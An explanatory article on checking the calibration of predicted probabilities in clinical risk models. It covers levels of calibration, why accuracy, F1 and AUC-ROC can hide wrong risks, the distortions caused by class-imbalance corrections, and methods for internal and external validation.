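# Checking the calibration of predicted probabilities in clinical risk models

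## What a predicted risk claims and what can be checked

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, to calculate the probability that the patient has or will develop some condition. The condition, which may be diabetes, a heart attack or death, is called the event, and the probability is called the patient's predicted risk. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) say in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that thousands of such models are published each year. Few are ever used in the clinic, but some are used routinely. For example, UK doctors widely use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease when they discuss diet or statins.

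Suppose a doctor uses such a model and tells a patient that their ten-year risk of a heart attack is 20%. Whether or not the patient has a heart attack in that time, the outcome does not show that the prediction was wrong, because a 20% risk allows for both. A single patient's outcome can disprove a prediction only if the predicted risk was exactly 0% or 100%.

Outcomes in a group of patients can show that a predicted risk of 20% is wrong. The prediction is right if, among many patients given a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 have the event. This agreement between predicted risks and outcomes is called calibration. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, expresses it as an equality between the sum of the predictions and the number of events over a given set of cases. If this holds, a clinic with 500 patients at 20% should see 100 events, but the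 predictions don't identify which patients will have them.

The choice of group also determines what a patient's risk means. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, point out that a model's estimate for an individual is the probability of the event among people with the same values of the predictors, the model's inputs. Different predictors would put the patient in another group, with another probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, a figure that presumably came from data on women with the same gene mutation. Grouping women by both mutation and age might have produced a different figure, and both figures could be right for their own group. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, examines this case and several others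 and finds no way to assign a definitive risk to a single person. He proposes judging forecasts against what happened, which doesn't require assuming that "true probabilities" exist.

Treatment often depends on a predicted risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two cardiovascular models on 2 million UK patients, with 20% as the threshold for intervention. QRISK2-2011, which was well calibrated, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. NICE Framingham would select 206, because fewer than 20% of the men it gave a 20% risk had events.

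### Terms

Researchers fit a model to data from one set of patients, the development data, and test it on data from other patients, the validation data. The event rate in any group is the share of patients who have the event.

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). A risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, or one patient with the event for every four without. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the logit is about −1.39 for a risk of 20%, 0 for 50% and about +1.39 for 80%. Logistic regression, the traditional way to build a risk model, adds up the predictors' contributions on the logit scale and converts the total into a probability. Several calibration measures also use the logit scale.

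Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC-ROC, which is the probability that a random patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect ranking. Discrimination is separate from calibration, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

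### Three things that go by the name of confidence

Some software labels the predicted risk a confidence score. The CRASH tool is a model for patients with traumatic brain injury, and Riley and colleagues show its output for an imaginary 54-year-old whose predicted risk of death or severe disability within six months is 0.59. That number is untrustworthy if the event rate among many validation patients with predicted risks near 0.59 is clearly different.

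Beside the 59%, the same screen shows a range of 47.7% to 69.3%, labeled "confidence interval". This is a risk interval, a range around one patient's predicted risk that is meant to contain that patient's true risk. It is untrustworthy if intervals built the same way contain the true risk less often than the stated 95%. How often they contain it is called coverage, which is hard to test because nobody observes a true risk.

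Even a sound interval of this sort usually accounts only for chance in which patients were included in the development data. To measure how much other choices matter, Barreñada and colleagues repeatedly trained ovarian cancer models on new samples of 10,000 patients and applied them to the same 100 women. When only the sample varied, the middle 95% of the estimates for one woman spanned 0.04 on average. When they also varied the modeling method, how predictors were measured and which hospital supplied the data, the span grew to 0.39. The average AUC-ROC was 0.93 in both experiments.

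The third use of the word applies to the model as a whole. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, on 894 women. They found an AUC-ROC of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.93) and a calibration slope, which measures whether the predicted risks are too spread out, of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05). These intervals narrow as the number of validation patients grows, but they don't measure how sure anyone can be of one woman's risk. They are also untrustworthy if the same patients were used to fit the model, because the estimates are then too optimistic.

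### Four levels of calibration

"Calibrated" can be a weaker or stronger claim, depending on how finely one divides the patients. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues define four increasingly strict levels (mean, weak, moderate and strong) in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*.

A constructed example of 200 patients illustrates the differences. The model gives 100 of them a risk of 10%, 80 a risk of 25% and 20 a risk of 50%. The predicted risks add up to 40, and 40 patients have the event. The table shows three ways those 40 events could be distributed among the risk groups. It treats the event rate in each group as the true rate, but in real groups this small, event rates would vary considerably by chance.

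| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected events | Mean calibration only | Weak but not moderate | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 15 (15%) | 14 (14%) | 10 (10%) |
| 25% | 80 | 20 | 18 (22.5%) | 12 (15%) | 20 (25%) |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 7 (35%) | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) |
| All | 200 | 40 | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |

Mean calibration, or calibration in the large, requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. Every column meets it, with 40 events expected and 40 observed, an O/E ratio of 1. This is a weak requirement, because a model that gave all 200 patients a risk of 20% would also meet it, as would Dawid's weather forecaster, who announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half the days. Real models can still fail it. In the ADNEX test the O/E ratio was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than predicted.

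Weak calibration adds a condition on the spread of the predicted risks. One checks it by fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on the logit of the predicted risk. The coefficient, called the calibration slope, should be 1, and the intercept, fitted with the slope fixed at 1, should be 0. In the "mean calibration only" column, patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an event rate of 15%, and those with a predicted risk of 50% have an event rate of 35%. The predicted risks are too extreme at both ends, so the slope is about 0.5. Standard logistic regression automatically gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 on its own development data, so those values are not evidence that the model is well calibrated when they come from that data.

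Most people use "calibration" to mean moderate calibration, which requires that among patients with the same predicted risk, the event rate equals that risk. The "weak but not moderate" column has a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of exactly 0, but the event rate was 15% among patients with a predicted risk of 25%, and 70% among those with a predicted risk of 50%. The errors cancel in the fitted line because the predicted odds in the three groups (1/9, 1/3 and 1) are equally spaced on the logit scale, and the surplus of four events at each end balances the shortfall of eight in the middle. Van Calster and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in simulations by leaving a curved effect, or an interaction between two predictors, out of a model.

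Strong calibration requires the event rate to match the predicted risk for every combination of predictor values. In the "moderate" column, 20 of the 80 patients with a predicted risk of 25% have the event. Suppose 40 of the 80 are older non-smokers, 5 of whom have the event, and the other 40 are younger smokers, 15 of whom have it. The event rates are then 12.5% and 37.5%, so the prediction of 25% is right on average but wrong for both groups. Strong calibration would require 10 events in each group. The requirement applies only to predictors in the model, so it can still be met if an unmeasured gene divides the smokers into groups with different risks.

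Moderate calibration, unlike weak calibration, guarantees that acting on a model's predictions is, on average, at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one. Van Calster and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds at any risk threshold, when harms and benefits are weighted as that threshold implies.

### Why outcomes alone cannot confirm strong calibration

Part of the difficulty is that too few patients share each combination of predictor values. Van Calster and colleagues simulated four predictors with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. With 100 validation patients, many combinations contained only one person, so their observed event rate could only be 0 or 1. Even when they fitted the correct kind of model to 10,000 patients and tested it on 10,000 more, the event rates within combinations did not match the predicted risks. At 10 million, they matched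 almost perfectly. Real models often include continuous predictors such as age or a blood marker, and then nearly every patient has a unique combination, with a single outcome that fits almost any predicted risk.

More data would not fully solve this problem. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) compare two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, a random half of the days was chosen in advance to be rainy and the rest to be dry. A forecaster who knows only the date cannot tell the two worlds apart from their records, even though each day's probability of rain is 50% in the first and either 0% or 100% in the second.

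Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a limit on how narrow intervals for each person's true probability can be. Suppose a method guarantees that these intervals have 95% coverage without any assumption about how risk depends on the predictors. If no exact combination of predictor values ever recurs, the intervals must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, for at least 95% of new people. If everyone's risk is 50%, the intervals must therefore usually extend to 0 or 1, and their average width stays above a fixed minimum however large the sample. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that this minimum applies when the number of distinct combinations far exceeds the square of the sample size, and that the intervals may shrink when it is far below. With 1,000 patients that square is one million, while fifteen predictors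 with three values each make over 14 million combinations. Assuming, for example, that risk changes smoothly with age can give narrower intervals, but their coverage is then guaranteed only if the assumption holds.

Disproving strong calibration is much easier than proving it, since one badly calibrated subgroup is enough. One way is to compare predicted risks with event rates in subgroups chosen beforehand, for instance by sex or age. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that searches for the subgroup instead. It uses part of the validation data to learn where the model's errors appear to be, sorts the remaining patients by their predicted error, and checks whether the actual errors are concentrated at one end. On a model of mortality risk, it had more than twice the statistical power of existing tests. But passing the test does not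 prove that a model is strongly calibrated. The test assumes calibration unless the data show otherwise, and smaller subgroups have fewer patients to provide that evidence. It is more realistic to aim for moderate calibration and also check the larger subgroups.

### What makes a model miscalibrated

Overfitting is a common cause of miscalibration. A model too complex for the amount of development data picks up chance patterns, so on new patients its high predicted risks are too high and its low ones too low. In the simulations with four predictors, a model fitted to 100 patients had a calibration slope of 0.80 on 10,000 others, while a model fitted to 10,000 patients had a slope of 1.00. Differences in measurement also affect calibration. Laboratories use different assay kits, and two examiners may read the blood flow in one tumor differently on ultrasound, so the same patient can get a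 different predicted risk at another hospital. Patients and their care also differ between hospitals and over time. A university hospital may treat more people with the event than a regional one, and the predictors rarely account for all of the difference. European fertility clinics have come under pressure to transfer fewer embryos per IVF cycle and now freeze more of them for later. Van Calster and colleagues note that shifts like these can make even a carefully built model of IVF success poorly calibrated.

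## Why accuracy, F1 and AUC-ROC can hide wrong probabilities

Miscalibration often goes unnoticed because few researchers look for it. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite systematic reviews that found studies of risk models assess calibration far less often than discrimination. Most studies report the AUC-ROC, and those that use machine learning often add accuracy and the F1 score. A model can do well on all three even when its predicted risks are badly wrong.

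This example uses a new set of 200 constructed patients, divided into five groups of 40. Three models sort the patients into the same groups but differ in the risks they predict for those groups.

| Group | Patients | Events | Event rate | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 4% |
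| 4 | 40 | 18 | 45% | 55% | 45% | 51% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 85% | 70% | 99% |

Model B's risks equal the event rates, so it is moderately calibrated in these patients. Model A's risks are somewhat too extreme at both ends. Model C's risks are far off. They add up to about 3 expected events among the 120 patients in the first three groups, but 24 of those patients had an event.

### Accuracy and F1 count patients on each side of a threshold

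Accuracy and F1 both require a threshold. Patients whose predicted risk is at or above it count as high risk, and the others as low risk. A high-risk patient is a true positive (TP) if they have the event and a false positive (FP) if they do not. A low-risk patient is a false negative (FN) if they have the event and a true negative (TN) if they do not. With N patients in total, the usual measures are:

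- Accuracy, the share of patients on the correct side: (TP + TN) / N.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, the share of high-risk patients who have the event: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall, or sensitivity, the share of patients with the event who count as high risk: TP / (TP + FN).
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Software often uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. At that threshold the three models give these results:

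| Model | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 34 | 24 | 96 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| B | 28 | 12 | 42 | 118 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| C | 46 | 34 | 24 | 96 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Every measure in the table is calculated from the four counts, so a predicted risk affects the scores only by being above or below the threshold. Model C could give group 3 a risk of 49% instead of 4% and its scores would stay the same. This is why A and C get the same scores, although C's risks are much worse. A and B score differently only because A gives group 4 a risk of 55% and B gives it 45%.

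Model B, the calibrated model, has the worst F1. F1 is twice the number of high-risk patients who had the event, divided by the number of high-risk patients plus the number of patients with the event. Moving m more patients with event rate r into the high-risk category adds 2mr to the numerator and m to the denominator, so F1 rises whenever r is more than half the current F1. Model B's F1 is 0.51, so adding any group with an event rate above about 25% would raise it. Adding group 4, which has a rate of 45%, would raise it to 0.61, the same as the other models. Adding group 3 as well would lower F1 very slightly, because its rate of 30% is just under half of 0.61. In these patients, F1 is therefore highest with a cutoff between 30% and 45%, such as 40%, whatever threshold doctors have chosen.

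### AUC-ROC depends only on the ranking

The AUC-ROC needs no threshold. It is the proportion of pairs, each made up of one patient with the event and one without, in which the patient with the event has the higher predicted risk, counting ties as half. Here 70 patients with the event and 130 without make 9,100 pairs. The patient with the event has the higher predicted risk in 6,136 pairs, and 1,468 are ties, so the AUC-ROC is (6,136 + 734) / 9,100, or 0.755. It is the same for all three models.

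Replacing each predicted risk p with g(p), where g is any strictly increasing function, leaves the AUC-ROC unchanged. The function preserves the order of any two patients' risks, including ties, so each pair keeps its score and the average stays the same. Models A, B and C have the same AUC-ROC because their risks are strictly increasing functions of one another. A function that isn't strictly increasing, such as rounding that gives two groups the same risk, creates new ties and can change the AUC-ROC.

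Van Calster and colleagues give an extreme case in their guidance on performance measures. If someone divided every risk from ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model, by 100, its AUC-ROC would still be 0.91, but doctors following the model would advise against advanced surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer.

The poorly calibrated cardiovascular model NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC-ROC (0.776) than the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011 (0.771).

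### How wrong risks lead to wrong treatment

A treatment threshold reflects how a doctor weighs benefit against harm. Suppose treatment brings a benefit b to a patient who would have the event and does a harm h to one who would not. Treating a patient with risk p is worthwhile on average if p × b exceeds (1 − p) × h. The two sides are equal at the threshold t, so a doctor who treats patients with a risk of t or higher values h at t / (1 − t) times b. At a threshold of 10%, h is one-ninth of b, so the doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

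Net benefit uses this ratio to weigh false positives against true positives:

Net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, so a model is useful at a given threshold only if its net benefit is above 0 and above that of treating everyone.

At a 50% threshold a false positive costs as much as a true positive gains. Model A has a net benefit of (46 − 34) / 200 = 0.06, and model B has (28 − 12) / 200 = 0.08. The difference comes from group 4. Model A's inflated risk of 55% leads to treatment for all 40 patients, which helps 18 of them and harms 22. At lower thresholds the comparison changes:

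| Treatment threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.211 | 0.278 |
| 25% | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.173 | 0.133 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.30 |

At a 10% threshold, Model C leaves the first three groups untreated, with their 24 events, so its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone without a model. Model A loses no net benefit at 10% or 25%, because its errors do not change any group's treatment for the worse at those thresholds. It leaves group 1 untreated at 10%, but that group's event rate is exactly 10%, where treating and not treating are equally good. Net benefit at one threshold can therefore miss miscalibration too. It shows whether the errors matter for one decision, and researchers usually plot it over a range of reasonable thresholds in a decision curve.

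At a threshold of 50%, accuracy equals net benefit plus the share of patients without the event, here 0.65, so both put the models in the same order. At any other threshold, accuracy still gives equal weight to a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation, while net benefit weights them differently.

Wrong risk estimates can also mislead people where no fixed threshold exists. Van Calster and colleagues describe couples deciding about IVF. A model that overestimates the chance of a live birth gives them false hope, while one that underestimates it may lead a couple with good prospects to choose unnecessary treatment, exposing the woman to side effects such as ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome.

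### Oversampling and class weights

When few patients have the event, a model can reach high accuracy by classifying everyone as low risk. If the event rate is 1%, such a model is 99% accurate but identifies none of the patients who have the event. Many machine learning researchers attribute this to class imbalance and try to balance the two outcomes when developing the model. Random undersampling discards patients without the event, random oversampling duplicates patients with it, and SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates synthetic patients with the event by interpolating between real ones. Class weights leave the data unchanged but give each event more weight when the model is fitted.

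All of these methods inflate the predicted risks, and for the simpler ones we can calculate by how much. Suppose researchers keep every patient with the event and one in k of the others. In any group of similar patients, the odds of the event become k times as high, and a model fitted to these data predicts the higher odds. Copying each event k times, or giving it k times the weight, has the same effect. To balance the classes fully, k must equal (1 − event rate) / event rate. Every predicted risk rises by the natural logarithm of k on the logit scale, so the calibration intercept, which is negative when risks are too high on average, should be about −ln k. Multiplying every patient's odds by the same constant doesn't change their ranking, so the AUC-ROC should hardly change.

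van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumors, 20% of which were malignant. They fitted logistic regression models with three predictors to 2,695 of the women, with and without balancing, and tested them on the other 674. The AUC-ROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. At a threshold of 0.5, the models fitted to the original data had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity (the share of women without cancer who count as low risk) of 96%. After balancing, sensitivity was 69% to 75% and specificity 74% to 78%. These figures imply that F1 rose from about 0.42 to between 0.51 and 0.58, which looks like an improvement. But the balanced models' predicted odds were about four times too high, so a woman with a 20% risk of cancer would be told roughly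 50%. At treatment thresholds of 30% or more, their net benefit was negative, which is worse than treating no one. Lowering the original model's threshold to 19.2%, the event rate in the development data, gave similar sensitivity and specificity without distorting any risks.

Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and several kinds of model. For logistic regression the intercepts they found are very close to −ln k:

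| Outcome and model | Source | Event rate | Intercept, original data | −ln k | Intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian malignancy, logistic regression | van den Goorbergh and colleagues | 19.2% | 0.06 | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | Koch Andersen and colleagues | 34.9% | 0.03 | −0.62 | −0.61 to −0.67 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | Koch Andersen and colleagues | 11.1% | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.05 to −2.12 |
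| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | Koch Andersen and colleagues | 4.0% | −0.20 | −3.18 | −3.27 and −3.42; −1.81 with SMOTE |

Across all the datasets, the median AUC-ROC fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. In one case, a random forest predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised the AUC-ROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

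Class weights can have even larger effects when the event is very rare. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model whose developers gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else 1/125. These weights multiply the odds of suicide by 124, so if the model fits the weighted data well, a person with a true risk of 0.8% gets a predicted risk of 50%.

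In simulations that included more flexible algorithms than logistic regression, no model fitted to balanced data was better calibrated, on average, than the models fitted without correction (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024, *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*). The study combined six algorithms with four balancing methods and an uncorrected control. It covered 18 scenarios with event rates of 50%, 20% or 2%, and generated 2,000 datasets for each. The effect of balancing on discrimination depended on the algorithm. At an event rate of 2%, undersampling raised the median AUC-ROC of support vector machines from 0.71 to 0.84 and that of random forests from 0.78 to 0.82, but lowered that of XGBoost from 0.82 to 0.79. Plain logistic regression already had a median of 0.84 on the original data.

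Carriero and colleagues also found that random forests with random oversampling were an exception, staying well calibrated in the simulations at a 20% event rate. But when they fitted the same 30 models to data from 976 intensive care patients and tested them on 33,122 others, every model with an imbalance correction overestimated the risk of death, including the random forest with random oversampling.

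*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compares balancing methods for two kinds of tree-based model on five datasets. It concludes that SMOTE harms calibration only slightly and that its gains in discrimination usually justify the harm. It finds undersampling dangerous, with damage that grows steeply as events become rarer. Koch Andersen and colleagues' results partly agree. In their data on intensive care deaths, a tree-based model had an intercept of −3.16 after undersampling but only −0.36 after SMOTE. However, they found that SMOTE did not generally improve discrimination, and that with logistic regression it inflated risks as much as the other methods did.

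Since the inflation is predictable, one could try to reverse it by dividing the odds by k. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* proposes a correction for models trained on balanced data, and reports that it generally improved performance in simulations and in data from a stroke trial. It is less dependable for some tree-based models. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) shows that after such an adjustment a random forest's average prediction can still vary with its settings, such as how many predictors it considers at each split. Another remedy is to recalibrate on observed outcomes, but as van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out, balancing and then recalibrating is worthwhile only if balancing has improved discrimination. For most clinical models it is better to fit the original data and set the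 threshold on clinical grounds.

### Guidance on which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 performance measures for medical AI by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that no other set of risks can score better on average than the correct ones. It should also either describe only statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of wrong decisions, without mixing the two. In the published version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), 17 measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

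In one of their simulations, accuracy, an improper measure, was higher for distorted risks than for the correct ones. About 30% of the simulated patients had the event, and the decision threshold was 10%. The distortion cut every risk below 50% to a tenth of its value and pushed the others close to 100%. Accuracy was 0.41 for the correct risks and 0.74 for the distorted ones, while the AUC-ROC was 0.746 for both. The distortion raised accuracy because it moved most patients below the 10% threshold, and most patients did not have the event. It also caused more events to be missed, but accuracy gives a missed event no more weight than a false positive.

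The same thing happened with real patients when Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, whose risks had been too low. At the usual 10% threshold for advanced surgery, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, so the corrected model looked worse on both measures. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that recalibration put 13 more cancers and 105 more benign tumors above the threshold. That is about eight unnecessary operations per additional cancer, and using a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine, so net benefit rose slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444.

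The guidance also criticizes F1 for being hard to interpret and for ignoring true negatives. Because it ignores them, F1 changes if the labels are swapped so that patients without the event count as the positives. In the constructed example, this swap gives model A an F1 of 0.77 and model B 0.81, which reverses their order.

The guidance recommends four things for every report: the AUC-ROC, a reliability diagram, net benefit with a decision curve (or a similar measure of clinical utility), and a plot showing predicted risks separately for patients with and without the event. Researchers may also report sensitivity and specificity, or positive and negative predictive value, but only as pairs. The guidance advises against accuracy, F1 and the other measures that summarize performance at one threshold in a single number.

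Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when events are rare, because they think the AUC-ROC makes a model that would raise many false alarms look better than it is. Van Calster and colleagues reply that net benefit explicitly accounts for the harm of false alarms, and that the precision-recall curve leaves out true negatives. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where true negatives are hard to define. Their argument is convincing for models that guide treatment of individual patients, because correctly sparing a patient an operation is part of the benefit.

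Good scores on the recommended measures do not prove that using a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can have good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients through the treatment decisions it guides.

### When the ranking is enough

Calibration does not matter for decisions that depend only on how patients rank by risk. Suppose a clinic has 40 places in a prevention program and wants to give them to the patients most likely to have the event. It would choose group 5, which has 28 events, whether it used model A, B or C. With 80 places, it would choose groups 4 and 5, which have 46 events in total. For this purpose, a model with better discrimination would be preferable even if its predicted risks were wrong.

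Even then, AUC-ROC is only a rough guide, because it gives equal weight to all pairs of patients, including pairs in which neither patient has any chance of a place. The clinic can answer its question directly by counting the events among the 40 chosen patients.

Ranking can also be enough when a hospital can choose its cutoff from its own data. Van Calster and colleagues looked for the ADNEX cutoff with the lowest expected harm, counting a missed cancer as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation. The best cutoff was 6% before recalibration and 15% after it, and the expected harm was the same. But finding such a cutoff takes outcome data from local patients, and the cutoff suits only one weighting of the harms. A patient who weighs them differently needs a calibrated risk estimate.

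The clinic with 80 places faces the same difficulty if the treatment is worthwhile only for patients with a risk of at least 50%. It should then leave half the places empty, because the event rate in group 4 is 45%. The clinic could see this from model B's risks, but models A and C put that group's risk above 50%.

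## Choosing the patients to test on

A model can look well calibrated in one set of patients and badly calibrated in another. Its apparent performance is how well it does on the development data, the same data used to build it. Internal validation uses only the development data to estimate how the model would do in new patients from the same population. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another source, such as a different hospital or a later year.

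### Why development data prove nothing about calibration

Researchers usually fit logistic regression by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. With those coefficients, one equation holds for each predictor x:

Σ (y − p) × x = 0

Here y is a patient's outcome (1 or 0), p is the predicted risk, and the sum runs over all development patients. The intercept acts as a predictor that equals 1 for everyone, so its equation is Σ (y − p) = 0, which means the predicted risks add up to the number of events. The blog statsandstuff gives the example of a model that predicts whether an English major is a man, partly from whether the student likes Jane Austen. Among students who like her, the predicted probabilities of being a man must add up to the actual number of men.

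The calibration check then fits a second regression, of the outcome on the logit of p. That logit is a weighted sum of the predictors, so adding up the equations with the same weights gives Σ (y − p) × logit(p) = 0. Together with Σ (y − p) = 0, this is the condition for a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. It holds however overfitted the model is, even if every predictor is random noise. A user of the statistics package Stata asked about this in a forum thread titled *calibration slope*. The user had fitted a model with one predictor, checked it on the same data and got perfect calibration results, which seemed wrong.

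### A slope of exactly 1 in new patients

The calibration slope need not be 1 in new patients. Yet *Development of a short-term prognostic model* (Deng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a slope of 1.000 and an intercept of 0.000 both in the development data and in patients from a second hospital. The model predicts death within 28 days in people with liver failure caused by hepatitis B. The researchers started with 34 candidate predictors in 113 patients from Dalian, China. Lasso regression, which sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, left four. Ordinary logistic regression then reduced these to three: INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots), creatinine and the inflammatory protein IL-6. The model's AUC-ROC was 0.826 in Dalian and 0.814 in the 46 test patients from Taiyuan.

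The equations above explain the exact values in Dalian but not those in Taiyuan, which are unlikely to be due to chance. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that 12 of the 46 Taiyuan patients died. With so few deaths and this AUC-ROC, the calibration slope of a perfectly calibrated model would have a standard error of about 0.36. The slope could easily fall anywhere between 0.3 and 1.7, and would round to 1.000 in about one of every 900 tests.

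A slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of exactly 0 would arise if the risks used in the check had been fitted to the Taiyuan outcomes. An analyst might have refitted the three predictors in the new patients, but converting the published score into a risk could have the same effect. The score is 1.73 × ln(INR) + 1.98 × ln(creatinine) + 2.37 × ln(IL-6). It has no intercept, and its weights match the odds ratios in the paper's regression table, whereas logistic regression uses the logarithms of odds ratios. The score can rank patients, but it needs a further step to give a probability. If that step is a logistic regression of the outcome on the score in the validation patients, the resulting risks must have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 in those patients.

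The paper also includes a nomogram, a chart for reading off a patient's risk, and risks taken from it would not have this property. Deng and colleagues do not report in the methods section how they calculated the risks of the Taiyuan patients, so the two exact values remain unexplained and are not evidence that the model is calibrated in new patients.

A proper test fixes the whole equation, including the intercept, before using the new outcomes. An example in the documentation for the statistics package SAS calculates each test patient's logit from the training model and then regresses the test outcomes on it. Fixed models are rarely perfectly calibrated on new patients. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model that its developers applied unchanged to 152 later patients, who closely resembled the earlier ones. The AUC-ROC was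 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.79) and the intercept was −1.23.

### Internal validation

Suppose a team has only the 200 constructed patients used to compare models A, B and C, of whom 70 had the event. The simplest method is to set aside 60 patients at random, fit the model to the other 140 and test it once on the 60. This estimates how well that particular model would predict in similar patients. In a small sample, the model overfits more because it is fitted to fewer patients, and the test is imprecise. Even if the predicted risks were exactly right, like model B's, the slope in 60 such patients would range by chance from about 0.4 to 1.6, compared with about 0.7 to 1.3 in all 200.

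Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) measured the same problem for discrimination in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using data on 20,207 trauma patients. They repeatedly drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients and fitted a model with four real predictors of death and ten that were noise. The model had an AUC-ROC of 0.815 when fitted to all the patients. In small samples, its apparent AUC-ROC ranged from 0.7 to almost 1. When they held out 30% of a small sample, the AUC-ROC in the held-out patients was too low on average and varied widely. They also warn that a team disappointed by one random split may be tempted to try others until the result looks good.

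When the sample is very large, holding out patients for testing leaves plenty of data for fitting the model. In *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, Habbous, Austin and colleagues (2026) held out 30% of 12 million adults in Ontario, which left more than 8 million for fitting. But with that much data there is little overfitting for the test to detect.

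Cross-validation uses every patient for both fitting and testing. The team divides the 200 patients into ten groups of 20, fits the model to nine groups and predicts risks for the tenth, then repeats this until it has left out each group once. Every patient then has an out-of-fold prediction, which comes from a model fitted without that patient. Researchers often calculate a performance measure in each group and average the ten results, but 20 patients with about seven events are too few for a useful calibration slope. Pooling the 200 predictions and calculating the slope once is better.

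The result estimates how well the modeling procedure works when applied to 180 patients, so it slightly understates the performance of the final model, which the team fits to all 200. It also depends on how the patients were divided. Repeating the process with new divisions and averaging the results reduces this dependence.

Pooling can mislead if the groups have different event rates. For example, a model with no predictors gives everyone the event rate in the patients used to fit it. If 70 of 200 patients had the event and the team leaves out one patient at a time, a patient with the event gets a risk of 69/199, or 34.7%, and a patient without it gets 70/199, or 35.2%. Every patient with the event ranks below every patient without it, so the AUC-ROC is 0 instead of 0.5. If the team instead leaves out one group of 20 at a time, with seven events in each group, everyone gets 63/180, or 35%,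 and the AUC-ROC is 0.5.

Bootstrapping estimates how much the apparent performance overstates the truth, an excess called optimism. Collins and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Fit the model to all 200 patients and measure its apparent performance.
2. Draw 200 patients at random from the same 200, with replacement. Some will appear more than once, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Repeat every modeling step on this sample, including the selection of predictors.
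4. Measure the new model's performance in the bootstrap sample and in the original 200 patients. The first result minus the second is the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times, and subtract the average optimism from the apparent performance.

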